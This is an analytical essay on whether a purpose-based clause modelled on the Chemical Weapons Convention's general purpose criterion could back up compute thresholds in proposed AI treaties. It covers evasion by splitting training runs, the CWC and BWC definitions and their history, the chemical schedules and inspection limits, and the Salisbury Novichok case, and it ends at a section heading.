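# The general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a backstop against evasion of AI training thresholds

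## What problem would a purpose-based ban solve?

Nearly all states have given up chemical and biological weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. Both treaties base their prohibitions on the reason for holding a substance, rather than on a closed list of substances, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Armies used chlorine as a poison gas in the First World War, but it also purifies drinking water, so a flat ban on it would be absurd. A ban on named agents alone would miss any that the negotiators had failed to name. Under the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medical research or protection against gas. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a commentary from India's national authority for the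 CWC, adds that the kind and amount of the chemical must also fit that purpose, which guards against a holder who only claims good intentions. The CWC's three lists of chemicals, the schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. A chemical meant for weapons counts as a weapon whether or not it is on the schedules, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a primer for student delegates, notes.

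Most proposals to limit artificial intelligence by treaty would ban or supervise the training of any AI system that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Such a threshold is easy to state and hard to dispute, but anyone who wants to evade the rule knows exactly what to stay under. A purpose clause, a treaty provision that bans an activity because of its aim, whatever its size, might back up the threshold as the general purpose criterion backs up the convention's schedules. Whether it would help depends on how people could get under the threshold, and therefore on what the threshold measures.

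### Compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numerical values, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting the parameters until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in a training run, where each operation is a single calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work that performs 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 of these chips for a week, if they never idled.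 The later Nvidia H100 has become the usual yardstick for chip capacity, and one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100.

Training thresholds limit the computation used to train a model, although what people fear is the finished model's behaviour. The clearest explanation for this choice comes from work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a model treaty. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion piece by the same team, argues that limits on capability itself would be ideal, but that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be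 too late to contain them. Developers can estimate compute before a run begins. Outsiders can check it, at least in principle, because training needs specialised, expensive chips and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

Compute also tracks capability, though only roughly. Researchers have measured regular relations, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and the size of its errors, but its practical abilities improve less smoothly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way testers score the answers. Either way, a regulator who knows only a model's training compute can make a reasonable guess at its general ability but has little idea of its particular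 skills.

### The limits so far

Governments and treaty drafters have set very different training thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the figures from four treaty proposals: the MIRI draft agreement, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table lists them alongside the best-known measures from legislatures and governments.

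| Instrument | Limit on training compute | Limit on chip capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP: presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | – | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26: report to government (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking: report | Revoked 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million: duties on developers | – | Vetoed 2024 |
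| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24: ban; 10^22: prior approval and monitoring; 10^23 for further training of an existing model: ban | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster: registration and monitoring | Proposal, 2025 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25: ban | – | Proposal, 2025 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27: ban; 10^25: licence | 10^19 FLOP per second: ban; 10^17: licence | Proposal, 2025 |
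| Aguirre | 10^27: ban; 10^25: licence | 10^20 FLOP per second: ban; 10^18: licence | Proposal, 2025 |

The laws use the compute threshold as a filter. Developers who cross it face paperwork, testing and scrutiny. Heim and Koessler defend that use and hardly any other, because they consider compute so crude a proxy for risk that it generally should not determine a developer's obligations by itself. A treaty that bans all training above a threshold relies far more on the same proxy. The MIRI team accepts this because it sees nothing better that works in advance.

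The bans in the table set thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. MIRI chose the low end as the more cautious guess and says negotiators might change it. Its threshold is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from 2025.

A separate weakness is that existing rules on both sides of the Atlantic rely on self-reported compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction in its review has an independent technical way to confirm those figures, or to detect whether a developer has split a training run across reporting boundaries to stay below a threshold.

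### A hundred small sites

The MIRI draft agreement is a useful test case because its limits are low and the arithmetic behind them is public. Its limits on chips and on training complement each other. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) without registering them, on the theory that so few chips cannot be used to do much harm in a reasonable time.

An H100 performs just under 2 × 10^15 operations per second in FP8, a low-precision number format that trades accuracy for speed, so sixteen of them perform about 3.2 × 10^16. The drafters assume that the chips spend half their time on useful work, which they call realistic but optimistic. That leaves 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At this rate the sixteen chips reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, in about two years. MIRI remarks that a two-year run would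 be unprecedented and that somebody might notice.

A hundred such sites, each using its sixteen chips to work on a share of the same model, would together perform 10^24 FLOP in the same 7.3 days. Ten sites would need 73 days. No single site would hold more chips than the draft lets people keep unregistered, or do more computation than the draft leaves unmonitored.

This calculation assumes that a hundred scattered sites would do as much useful work as one data centre with the same 1,600 chips. Real sites would lose some of that work to coordination, perhaps a great deal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the risk was still serious enough for the team to widen its definition of a chip cluster in April 2026. At the 2025 price, the chips for the hundred sites would cost about $50 million, which rules out hobbyists and most criminals, but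 a government or a large company could easily afford it.

The draft agreement's text already covers this case. It defines a cluster to include chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are, so the hundred sites would count as one cluster of 1,600 H100s that should have been registered. This is a counting rule, which adds up the parts of a divided activity before comparing the total with a threshold. The EU's law has a different kind of counting rule, for successive stages of work on a model. But a counting rule works only if somebody knows that there are parts to add. Nobody registers a site of sixteen chips, so nobody visits it, and anyone who did would find a lawful number of machines doing a lawful amount of work. The building doesn't stand out either. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking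 cooling, and each hypothetical site has only about a sixth as many.

### Looking small and being small

Heim and Koessler list resistance to circumvention among the strengths of a compute threshold, because a developer who cuts compute to get under it generally ends up with a weaker and so less dangerous model. This is true of a developer who really does use less compute, but not of one who uses the full amount in places where nobody adds it up. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns of such evasion through "creative ways" to account for compute and through structuring, a banking term for breaking up a transaction so that each piece escapes a reporting rule.

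Threshold evasion covers two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, the training only looks small. The hundred sites are one example, but a developer could also split training over successive runs or over several companies with a common owner. Another method is to disguise training as a permitted activity. The MIRI draft agreement lets its technical body authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, some of them above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer might claim one falsely. Or the developer could call the work inference, the running of a finished model, which carries no obligation under any of the existing threshold laws that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares. In all of these cases the true total exceeds the limit, and complete and honest records would show a breach.

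In the other situation, the training is small, and complete records would show that everyone had obeyed the rule, but the result may still be dangerous.

Better methods are the main reason to expect this. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and reports that recent data suggest a faster decline. At threefold a year, training that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, a level at which the draft agreement would not monitor it. A later MIRI post, "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year", raises the possibility of a much faster decline in the compute needed to match an ability that some earlier model already had. At that rate, the same fall would take about fourteen months. The draft agreement would restrict research to slow this decline, and its authors concede that their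 numbers are a gamble on the restrictions working.

Some harmful models take little compute to train. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design model, to find toxic molecules rather than avoid them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. A limit on general-purpose training would not cover such a tool. Harmful models can also be made from existing ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. The draft allows further training of such a model up to 10^23 FLOP. Estimates cited by Heim and Koessler suggest that modest further training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in its original training compute.

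When a developer splits a large training run into parts that each look small, the ban already covers the conduct, and the difficulty is counting the parts together. A purpose clause would help if evaders found ways to divide the work that the counting rule missed, or if investigators could prove that the parts shared an aim more easily than that they belonged to a single computation. When the total computation really is below the threshold, the training is lawful even if every part is counted. Only a purpose clause could prohibit it without lowering the threshold or banning the research that makes small runs powerful.

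The comparison with poison gas is weakest for training runs that really are small. Sarin is known to be lethal, and its toxicity per milligram doesn't depend on how much there is, so a treaty can ignore the amount and restrict it by the holder's purpose. With AI, compute serves as a proxy for the hazard because nobody can measure the hazard before the model exists. Without a compute threshold, a state accusing another of a violation would have only a small run, a model of unknown ability and a theory about what somebody hoped to build. The MIRI draft agreement already contains some articles that depend on purpose. The question is whether a purpose-based ban would catch training that only looks small, training that really is small, or neither, without restricting the ordinary work below 10^22 FLOP that the draft is meant to leave free.

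## How do the two conventions define a weapon by its purpose?

Anyone drafting a purpose clause for AI training will probably start from the wording of the two conventions, which differs in a way that affects what an accuser has to prove. The CWC's clause refers to what the holder intends, while the main clause of the BWC, which is two decades older, does not mention intention.

### The chemical clause

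Article II, paragraph 1 of the CWC defines a chemical weapon in three parts, which cover chemicals, munitions and devices, and equipment for using them. The general purpose criterion is in the part on chemicals and consists of three phrases.

The opening phrase, "toxic chemicals and their precursors", covers almost everything a chemical plant makes. Under Article II, paragraph 2, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The definition sets no minimum potency. Aspirin and bleach both qualify, because enough of either can kill a person. The chemical's origin and method of production do not matter, so natural poisons count too. The definition excludes harm by other routes, such as the blast of an explosive, and harm to plants. The convention mentions herbicides only in its preamble,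 and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* treats that mention as adding no new constraint.

A precursor is any reactant that takes part "at any stage" in making a toxic chemical, by whatever method. Many precursors are mild substances with large civilian markets. Perry Robinson (1998) points out in *The CWC Verification Regime* that the treaty thus extends to any activity involving toxic chemicals or the materials for them. Read alone, the definition's opening phrase would make every pharmacy a store of chemical weapons.

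The next phrase lets the pharmacies out again: "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Article II, paragraph 9, has four headings for these purposes:

- peaceful purposes, with industry, agriculture, research, medicine and pharmaceuticals as the named examples;
- protective purposes, which must relate directly to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
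- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Any purpose outside the four headings is prohibited, whether or not the drafters foresaw it. They did not need to specifically ban poisoning a political opponent or gassing a railway station, because neither fits any of the headings. The list is partly open-ended, though, since the first heading ends with "other peaceful purposes", which the drafters did not define.

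The military heading exists because armies routinely use poisonous substances, such as the fuels, lubricants and cleaners mentioned in the US analysis, without meaning to poison anyone. The protective heading lets troops train with their defensive equipment and learn to trust it. Governments have disagreed about which chemicals the law-enforcement heading allows police to use.

The last phrase, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", removes the exception if a holder's stock does not fit its claimed purpose. For type, the US analysis gives the example of police, who may use some toxic chemicals but may not use nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners.

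### Intention and fit

A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it passes both an intent test and a type-and-quantity test. Its holder must intend to use it for a permitted purpose, and its type and quantity must fit that purpose.

The intent test has no minimum amount. A gram of poison kept for a murder meets the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, and so does a precursor bought to make it. Intent is hard to prove because it exists in a person's head or in an organisation's orders and plans. The drafters also did not specify whose intention counts. A company might make a pesticide ingredient in good faith and sell it to a ministry that wants it for weapons. Article VI, paragraph 2, partly resolves this by obliging each government to ensure that people on its territory make, keep, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Perry Robinson describes this provision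 as the criterion restated as a positive obligation, and it makes the government answerable for both buyer and seller if both are on its territory.

The type-and-quantity test concerns things that an outsider can examine: which chemical is held, how much of it, and how much the stated purpose would use up. An inspector or accuser who can show a mismatch does not also have to prove what the holder intended. On the wording, somebody who really means to treat drinking water but keeps fifty years' supply loses the exception, because it requires both a lawful purpose and a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

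### One drum of chlorine

Suppose a town's waterworks treats 50 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It uses 100 kilograms of chlorine a day, so a one-tonne drum lasts ten days, and the ten drums in its yard last a little over three months. Chlorine is a toxic chemical, but the drums are not weapons, because the purpose is peaceful and the type and amount are what one would expect for it.

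Then civil war reaches the town and a commander takes over the works. He orders his men to keep one drum by the fence and open it when the wind blows towards the enemy. That drum is now a chemical weapon, although its contents are the same. It still passes the type-and-quantity test, since a waterworks has good reason to hold a drum of chlorine. An inspector would still count ten drums, the expected number. Only evidence of the commander's plan, such as a written order or a soldier's testimony, would show that one of them had become a weapon.

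If there were no commander but the yard held 2,000 drums, the town would have roughly 55 years' supply, since it uses about 37 a year. The manager may insist that all of it is for drinking water, but anybody who knows how much water the town uses could work out that this is far too much. Unless he can show another lawful use, such as supplying the whole country from the yard, the quantity is not consistent with a lawful purpose. With a flask of sarin in the same yard, the type would be inconsistent with that purpose however small the flask was, because nobody treats water with sarin.

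If the 2,000 drums were instead at a plastics factory that used chlorine by the trainload, there would be no discrepancy. Perry Robinson lists chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as widely and heavily used industrial intermediates that were also the first generation of war gases. For chemicals like these, the test that outsiders can apply is weakest where lawful demand is greatest, because a large enough business can hide an arsenal within its ordinary stock. An accuser is then left with the intent test.

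### The biological clause

Article I of the BWC covers biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce), including synthetic copies. Each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep them "of types and in quantities that have no justification" on peaceful grounds, of which the clause names two, prophylactic and protective. Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal note for the United Nations, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion.

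Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, records how negotiators explained the BWC's two named aims. "Prophylactic" covers diagnosis, therapy and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, clothing, air and water filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, but does not allow a government to hold germs for defence, retaliation or deterrence. Nobody settled which other purposes count as peaceful, though Goldblat assumes that scientific experiments do. The CWC's list of permitted purposes is more specific and has headings for military uses and law enforcement, which the BWC lacks.

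On its face, the BWC's wording requires an accuser to show that the type and quantity of an agent have no peaceful justification, but not to prove anyone's intentions. A government therefore cannot defend holding a tonne of anthrax spores by claiming that it means no harm.

The drawback appears with small amounts. Both conventions cover botulinum toxin, because a toxin is both a chemical and a biological product. Doctors inject it in billionths of a gram, so a kilogram in a military store would be indefensible under either treaty. But suppose a hospital pharmacist sets aside one ordinary clinical vial to poison a patient, and national law applies the treaty definitions to individuals. The vial is a weapon under the CWC's definition, because murder is not a permitted purpose. Under the BWC's definition, the answer depends on what "justification" means. The clause does not cover the vial if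 it is enough that a hospital could justify having one, but it does if this pharmacist has to justify this vial, in which case the holder's purpose matters after all.

Tuzmukhamedov's label, with purpose as its third element, fits the stricter reading. Several of the BWC's review conferences, where the parties take stock of the treaty, have leaned toward that reading too, reaffirming that any use of agents or toxins inconsistent with peaceful purposes violates Article I. That settles the matter once somebody has used an agent, but it helps less in a case of possession, where the accuser has only the agent itself as evidence.

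Goldblat doubts that outsiders can judge even types and quantities. The parties have never agreed how much of an agent each purpose requires, and they have no duty to declare what they hold. Nuclear inspectors can compare how much material enters a plant with how much leaves it, but he considers such accounting impracticable for biological agents. The BWC does not restrict research, so a laboratory can develop an agent through research and then quickly produce it in significant quantities. He concludes that the requirement of a justification "does not carry sufficient weight". He also remarks that hostile intentions "cannot be verified". The BWC's drafters chose a test that does not depend on proving intentions, but they did not require parties to supply the figures needed to apply it. Quantities are easier to judge in the chlorine example only because water engineers know how much chlorine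 a town needs.

Both conventions also ban hardware, based on what it was designed to do. The BWC covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". When Switzerland ratified, it reserved the right to decide which items this meant. The United States objected, arguing that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have no other use, or that they were intended to be capable of the banned use. Goldblat comments that few items would qualify.

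The CWC similarly defines munitions and equipment by their design. A munition is a chemical weapon if it was "specifically designed" to do harm through toxic chemicals. Other equipment counts if it was specifically designed for use "directly" in connection with such munitions, and the US analysis takes "directly" to mean solely. The definition therefore excludes an ordinary howitzer or aircraft that could deliver gas, and a shell that can carry smoke. Design is easier to prove than intention because it leaves evidence in the object, but a drum of chlorine contains no such evidence of its purpose.

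### Weapons in pieces

The CWC's definition opens with the words "together or separately", which apply to all three of its parts. A stock of nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon even if its owner has no shells to put it in, and empty shells designed for nerve agent are chemical weapons even if the country has no nerve agent. Without those words, a state could store the agent and the shells separately and argue that it possessed no weapon until it brought them together.

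The makers of a binary weapon store its poison as two chemicals, each less toxic than the finished agent, which mix and react inside the munition, usually on the way to the target. Keeping the chemicals apart makes the weapon safer to store and transport. If the negotiators had banned only the finished agent, an owner of binary weapons could also have truthfully said that he held no nerve agent.

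The Chemical Weapons Convention covers binary munitions in several of its definitions, and the wording is already in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The definition of a toxic chemical includes chemicals that form inside munitions. The definition of a precursor includes "any key component of a binary or multicomponent chemical system". The key component is the precursor that matters most to the toxicity of the final product and reacts rapidly with the other ingredients. The other ingredient may be as ordinary as an alcohol, but it is also a precursor because it is a reactant, so it too is a weapon if its holder intends it for a munition. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes plants that fill the containers for binary munitions or load those containers into them, so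 a plant that handles only one of the ingredients can qualify.

Other provisions deal with division among owners. Under Article I, a state may not transfer chemical weapons to anyone, "directly or indirectly", or help anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. According to the US analysis, this is meant to stop a state from getting round its obligations by working through other entities, such as companies. The negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent when the company that developed it is partly state-owned but located in another country, so they decided to attach jurisdiction and control to places. Each state is responsible for any chemical weapons in places that it governs or controls, whoever owns them, and for any that it owns or possesses elsewhere.

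These provisions are the closest the CWC comes to a rule against splitting up a weapons programme, and they work without adding up the parts. Each part is itself a weapon if it has the prohibited purpose, so dividing the programme gives its owner no legal advantage. A compute threshold gives no such status to a site with sixteen AI chips, because only the total counts.

The type-and-quantity test gives less protection against splitting. A hundred traders could each hold an amount that suited a business of their size, and the Convention does not specify whether an inspector should add their stocks together. Article II does use a national total in its definition of a production facility, which depends partly on whether an unlisted chemical has any permitted use above one tonne a year on a state's whole territory. Without a similar total for stocks, an accuser would have to show that the traders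 were working for one programme, which is again a question of intent.

### How negotiators came to prefer purpose to a list

The preference for defining weapons by purpose goes back to a conference on the arms trade, held in Geneva in May 1925 under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), an essay on a blog about disarmament law, reconstructs what the delegates said about gas. Senator Theodore Burton of the United States proposed an export ban that defined the poisonous gases it covered by their purpose, as those "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war".

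A French delegate, Colonel Réquin, asked whether anyone could separate the gases that were useless in war from those with both military and civilian uses. The conference's military committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, who reported that all the materials for chemical warfare were in everyday industrial use. One of them, Professor Mayer of the Collège de France, saw very little difference between manufacturing medicines and manufacturing war gases. Another, Professor Zanetti, warned that chemical factories could switch to war production almost overnight. Eighty years later, Thakur and Haru (2006) wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that satellites and reconnaissance aircraft cannot easily tell a nerve gas plant from one that makes weedkiller or ink for ballpoint pens.

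The committee rejected the export ban as impracticable in most cases. It also thought the ban unfair, because states with a chemical industry would keep the means of gas warfare while states without one could no longer buy them. The ban also faced a legal obstacle, since no universal treaty then in force prohibited the use of gas, so a shipment meant for war had no unlawful purpose. A purpose test can work only after the parties have agreed which purpose is forbidden, so the parties to an AI agreement would first have to settle what nobody may try to build.

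The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteriological ones. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that it did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling the weapons, but that it laid the foundation for banning the weapons themselves by discrediting these methods of war. Many governments signed with reservations that left them free to retaliate in kind.

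Once use was banned, the League's experts could turn to peacetime preparations. According to The Trench, a website that Zanders runs, the principles that lawyers later named the general purpose criterion came out of several years of technical committee meetings. Slides from The Trench (2015) trace the criterion's foundations to a special commission's report of May 1932, which also defined a chemical weapon. The League's disarmament conference never produced a treaty and formally closed in 1937.

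In 1968 a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva took up chemical and biological weapons again as a separate subject. Britain and a few other Western countries wanted to ban biological weapons first. The socialist states and many non-aligned ones wanted a single treaty for both, but they gave way. Britain tabled a draft in 1969. That November the United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons, which made agreement easier, and in February 1970 it renounced toxins for use in war. A British minister, Mr Godber, told Parliament that the final text covered much the same ground as the British draft but came directly from a Soviet redraft of March 1971 (Hansard, 1971). On 5 August 1971 the United States, and the Soviet Union with six allies, introduced separate but identical texts. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

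The BWC committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which took another twenty years. Delegations in Geneva worked on a single draft, the rolling text, which they revised from session to session, putting disputed wording in brackets. The chemical industry joined the talks from 1986, since inspectors would have to enter its plants, and trial inspections began in 1988. In August 1992 the chairman of the negotiating committee issued the complete draft, which contains the provisions on binary weapons. The draft's three-part definition of a chemical weapon is word for word the one the OPCW publishes as law today.

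Perry Robinson writes in *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson*, prepared for a British parliamentary committee, that the negotiators copied the criterion from the BWC. They added the word "intended" and a fuller list of permitted purposes. He explains that they did not simply ban a list of substances because some had civilian uses and science was certain to overtake any list. According to his 1998 paper, a list would have missed agents whose makers still kept their identity secret, toxic chemicals that nobody had yet discovered, and known ones that a new manufacturing process made feasible to produce.

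The definition is so open that governments have to work out for themselves what it covers. The US analysis predicts that most will probably look to the schedules instead, although the schedules do not determine what counts as a weapon.

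## What do lists and quantity limits add, and what happens to chemicals outside them?

According to a note above the schedules in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the lists identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons), based in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections.

The general purpose criterion covers far more chemicals than an inspectorate could watch. The schedules and their quantity limits pick out a manageable number of factories and laboratories that governments must report and inspectors may visit. Fewer people have to report making an unlisted chemical, so a breach involving one is harder to notice.

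### The limits

The annex's guidelines sort chemicals by commercial use as well as by danger. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no permitted use, mainly known warfare agents and their close chemical relatives. It includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals and important precursors that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry may make in such quantities. Phosgene, a war gas in the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because industry uses so much of it.

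The quantity limits are in a separate Verification Annex. Its rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* reproduces, limit both purpose and quantity. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, a shorter list than the four headings in Article II. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

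Production normally takes place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. The state may approve one more site for protective work and others for research or medicine, each making up to 10 kilograms a year. It must declare all these sites and open them to systematic inspection. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from both requirements, but this exemption does not apply to protective work, which would be the most convenient cover for a weapons programme.

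The one-tonne ceiling applies to the combined stocks of every holder in the country. The exempt laboratories hardly weaken it, because it would take more than ten thousand of them, each producing just under its limit for a year, to make a tonne. The margin is far smaller in the MIRI draft agreement, where two unregistered sites with sixteen chips each could together reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about a year.

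The rules that set the one-tonne ceiling also require the types and quantities of nerve agent a state holds to be "strictly limited" to what the permitted purposes can justify. A state with 50 kilograms of sarin and no good explanation is therefore in breach, although it is far below the ceiling.

For the other categories, the limits apply to what a plant or plant site produces in a year, and for Schedule 2 also to what it processes or consumes. UK government (2025) guidance for companies gives the declaration limits for Schedule 2. NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the inspection limits, which it describes as generally ten times higher. The limits for Schedule 3 are in the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), and those for unscheduled chemicals are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*.

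| Category | Declaration required | Routine inspection possible |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g a year for research or medicine | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
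| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes in total at one site | Above 200 tonnes |

The last two rows show that the negotiators went beyond lists. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, so a plant that handles these elements in bulk has some of the equipment and skills a weapons programme would need. The rule covers such plants whatever they make, unless the site makes only explosives or hydrocarbons.

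But inspections of these plants still depend on the lists. Their particular aim is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and inspectors may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Inspectors would not be looking for a new, unlisted nerve agent. The state gets at least 120 hours' notice, the visit lasts at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and inspectors see records only by agreement.

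Inspections are also rare. The OPCW chooses sites at random, with some weighting, and the treaty caps the number of inspections each country can receive in a year. For Schedule 3 sites and unscheduled plants combined, the cap is three plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 declared sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year. If all 100 were above the inspection limits, each could expect an inspection about once every twelve years. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20 inspections a year, or one per site every fifty years on average.

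### A plant that makes 29 tonnes

A factory that makes 29 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, all of it for dyes, is one tonne below the declaration limit. Its government may know about the factory but does not have to declare it to the OPCW. At 31 tonnes, the government would have to declare the site. Above 200 tonnes, the site could be selected at random for inspection.

If the manager sells one tonne to a buyer he knows wants it for poison gas, that tonne is a chemical weapon. The 30-tonne limit is no defence, because it only determines whether the government must declare the factory. But the sale takes less than 4 per cent of the factory's output, and international inspectors have no figures to compare it with. Somebody would have to learn of the sale another way, perhaps from an employee, a customs officer or an intercepted message. Another government could then ask for a challenge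 inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, but it would need to know which factory to name.

Ten such factories would together make 290 tonnes, yet none would be on the list of declared sites. The treaty partly addresses this through national totals. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* (Federation of American Scientists) requires each government to report how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with the trade figures broken down by partner country. Britain also collects reports from organisations that made, imported or exported Schedule 3 chemicals. According to UK government guidance, being counted in this total does not automatically make a company subject to inspection.

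The national figure might therefore include the output of the ten factories without showing where they were. An analyst could subtract the output of the declared sites and see that some production was unaccounted for, but not where it took place. Trade figures offer another check, because one country's reported exports should match another's imports. Neither check would reveal the one tonne sold for gas, since it came from ordinary production and would be included in the total.

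### Novichok in Salisbury

The gap between what the ban covers and what inspectors can see drew public attention in March 2018, when somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that two police officers were also poisoned, and that in late June two residents of nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, found a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess sprayed her wrists from it, fell ill within fifteen minutes and died nine days later. The British authorities identified the poison as a Novichok, one of several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War, and no Novichok was then on any of the Convention's schedules.

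Western governments knew of the Novichok programme by the 1990s, but they deliberately kept these agents out of the treaty negotiations because naming them might have exposed intelligence sources and drawn attention to a new class of poison. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published their structures in a book. Perry Robinson had argued against relying on a list partly because makers would keep their agents secret, and in this case the makers' adversaries kept them secret too.

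Using a Novichok as a weapon was still illegal, which Costanzi and Koblentz attribute to the general purpose criterion. Even if Novichoks had been on Schedule 1, the quantity limits would not have drawn attention to the batch, because a perfume bottle holds far less than the 100 grams that a laboratory may make without declaring it.

The criterion did not help identify who was responsible. Kelle, a former OPCW official, describes the exchange in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or by losing control of its own materials. It added that Russia had failed for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. The accusation about declarations did not depend on the schedules, because the duty to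 declare chemical weapons and the facilities that make them follows from the definition of a weapon.

Russia called the charge unfounded. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took its own samples, and several laboratories confirmed the chemical that Britain had reported. The OPCW's report called it a toxic chemical, without using the word Novichok. A post in *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018), a collection from the disarmament-law blog Arms Control Law, analyses Russia's denials. Russia argued that declarations concern only toxic chemicals produced for use in warfare, which according to the post puts the schedules at the centre of the prohibition.

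Governments imposed the penalties outside the OPCW. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the attack, and Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 diplomats and imposed sanctions.

### Adding the missing agents

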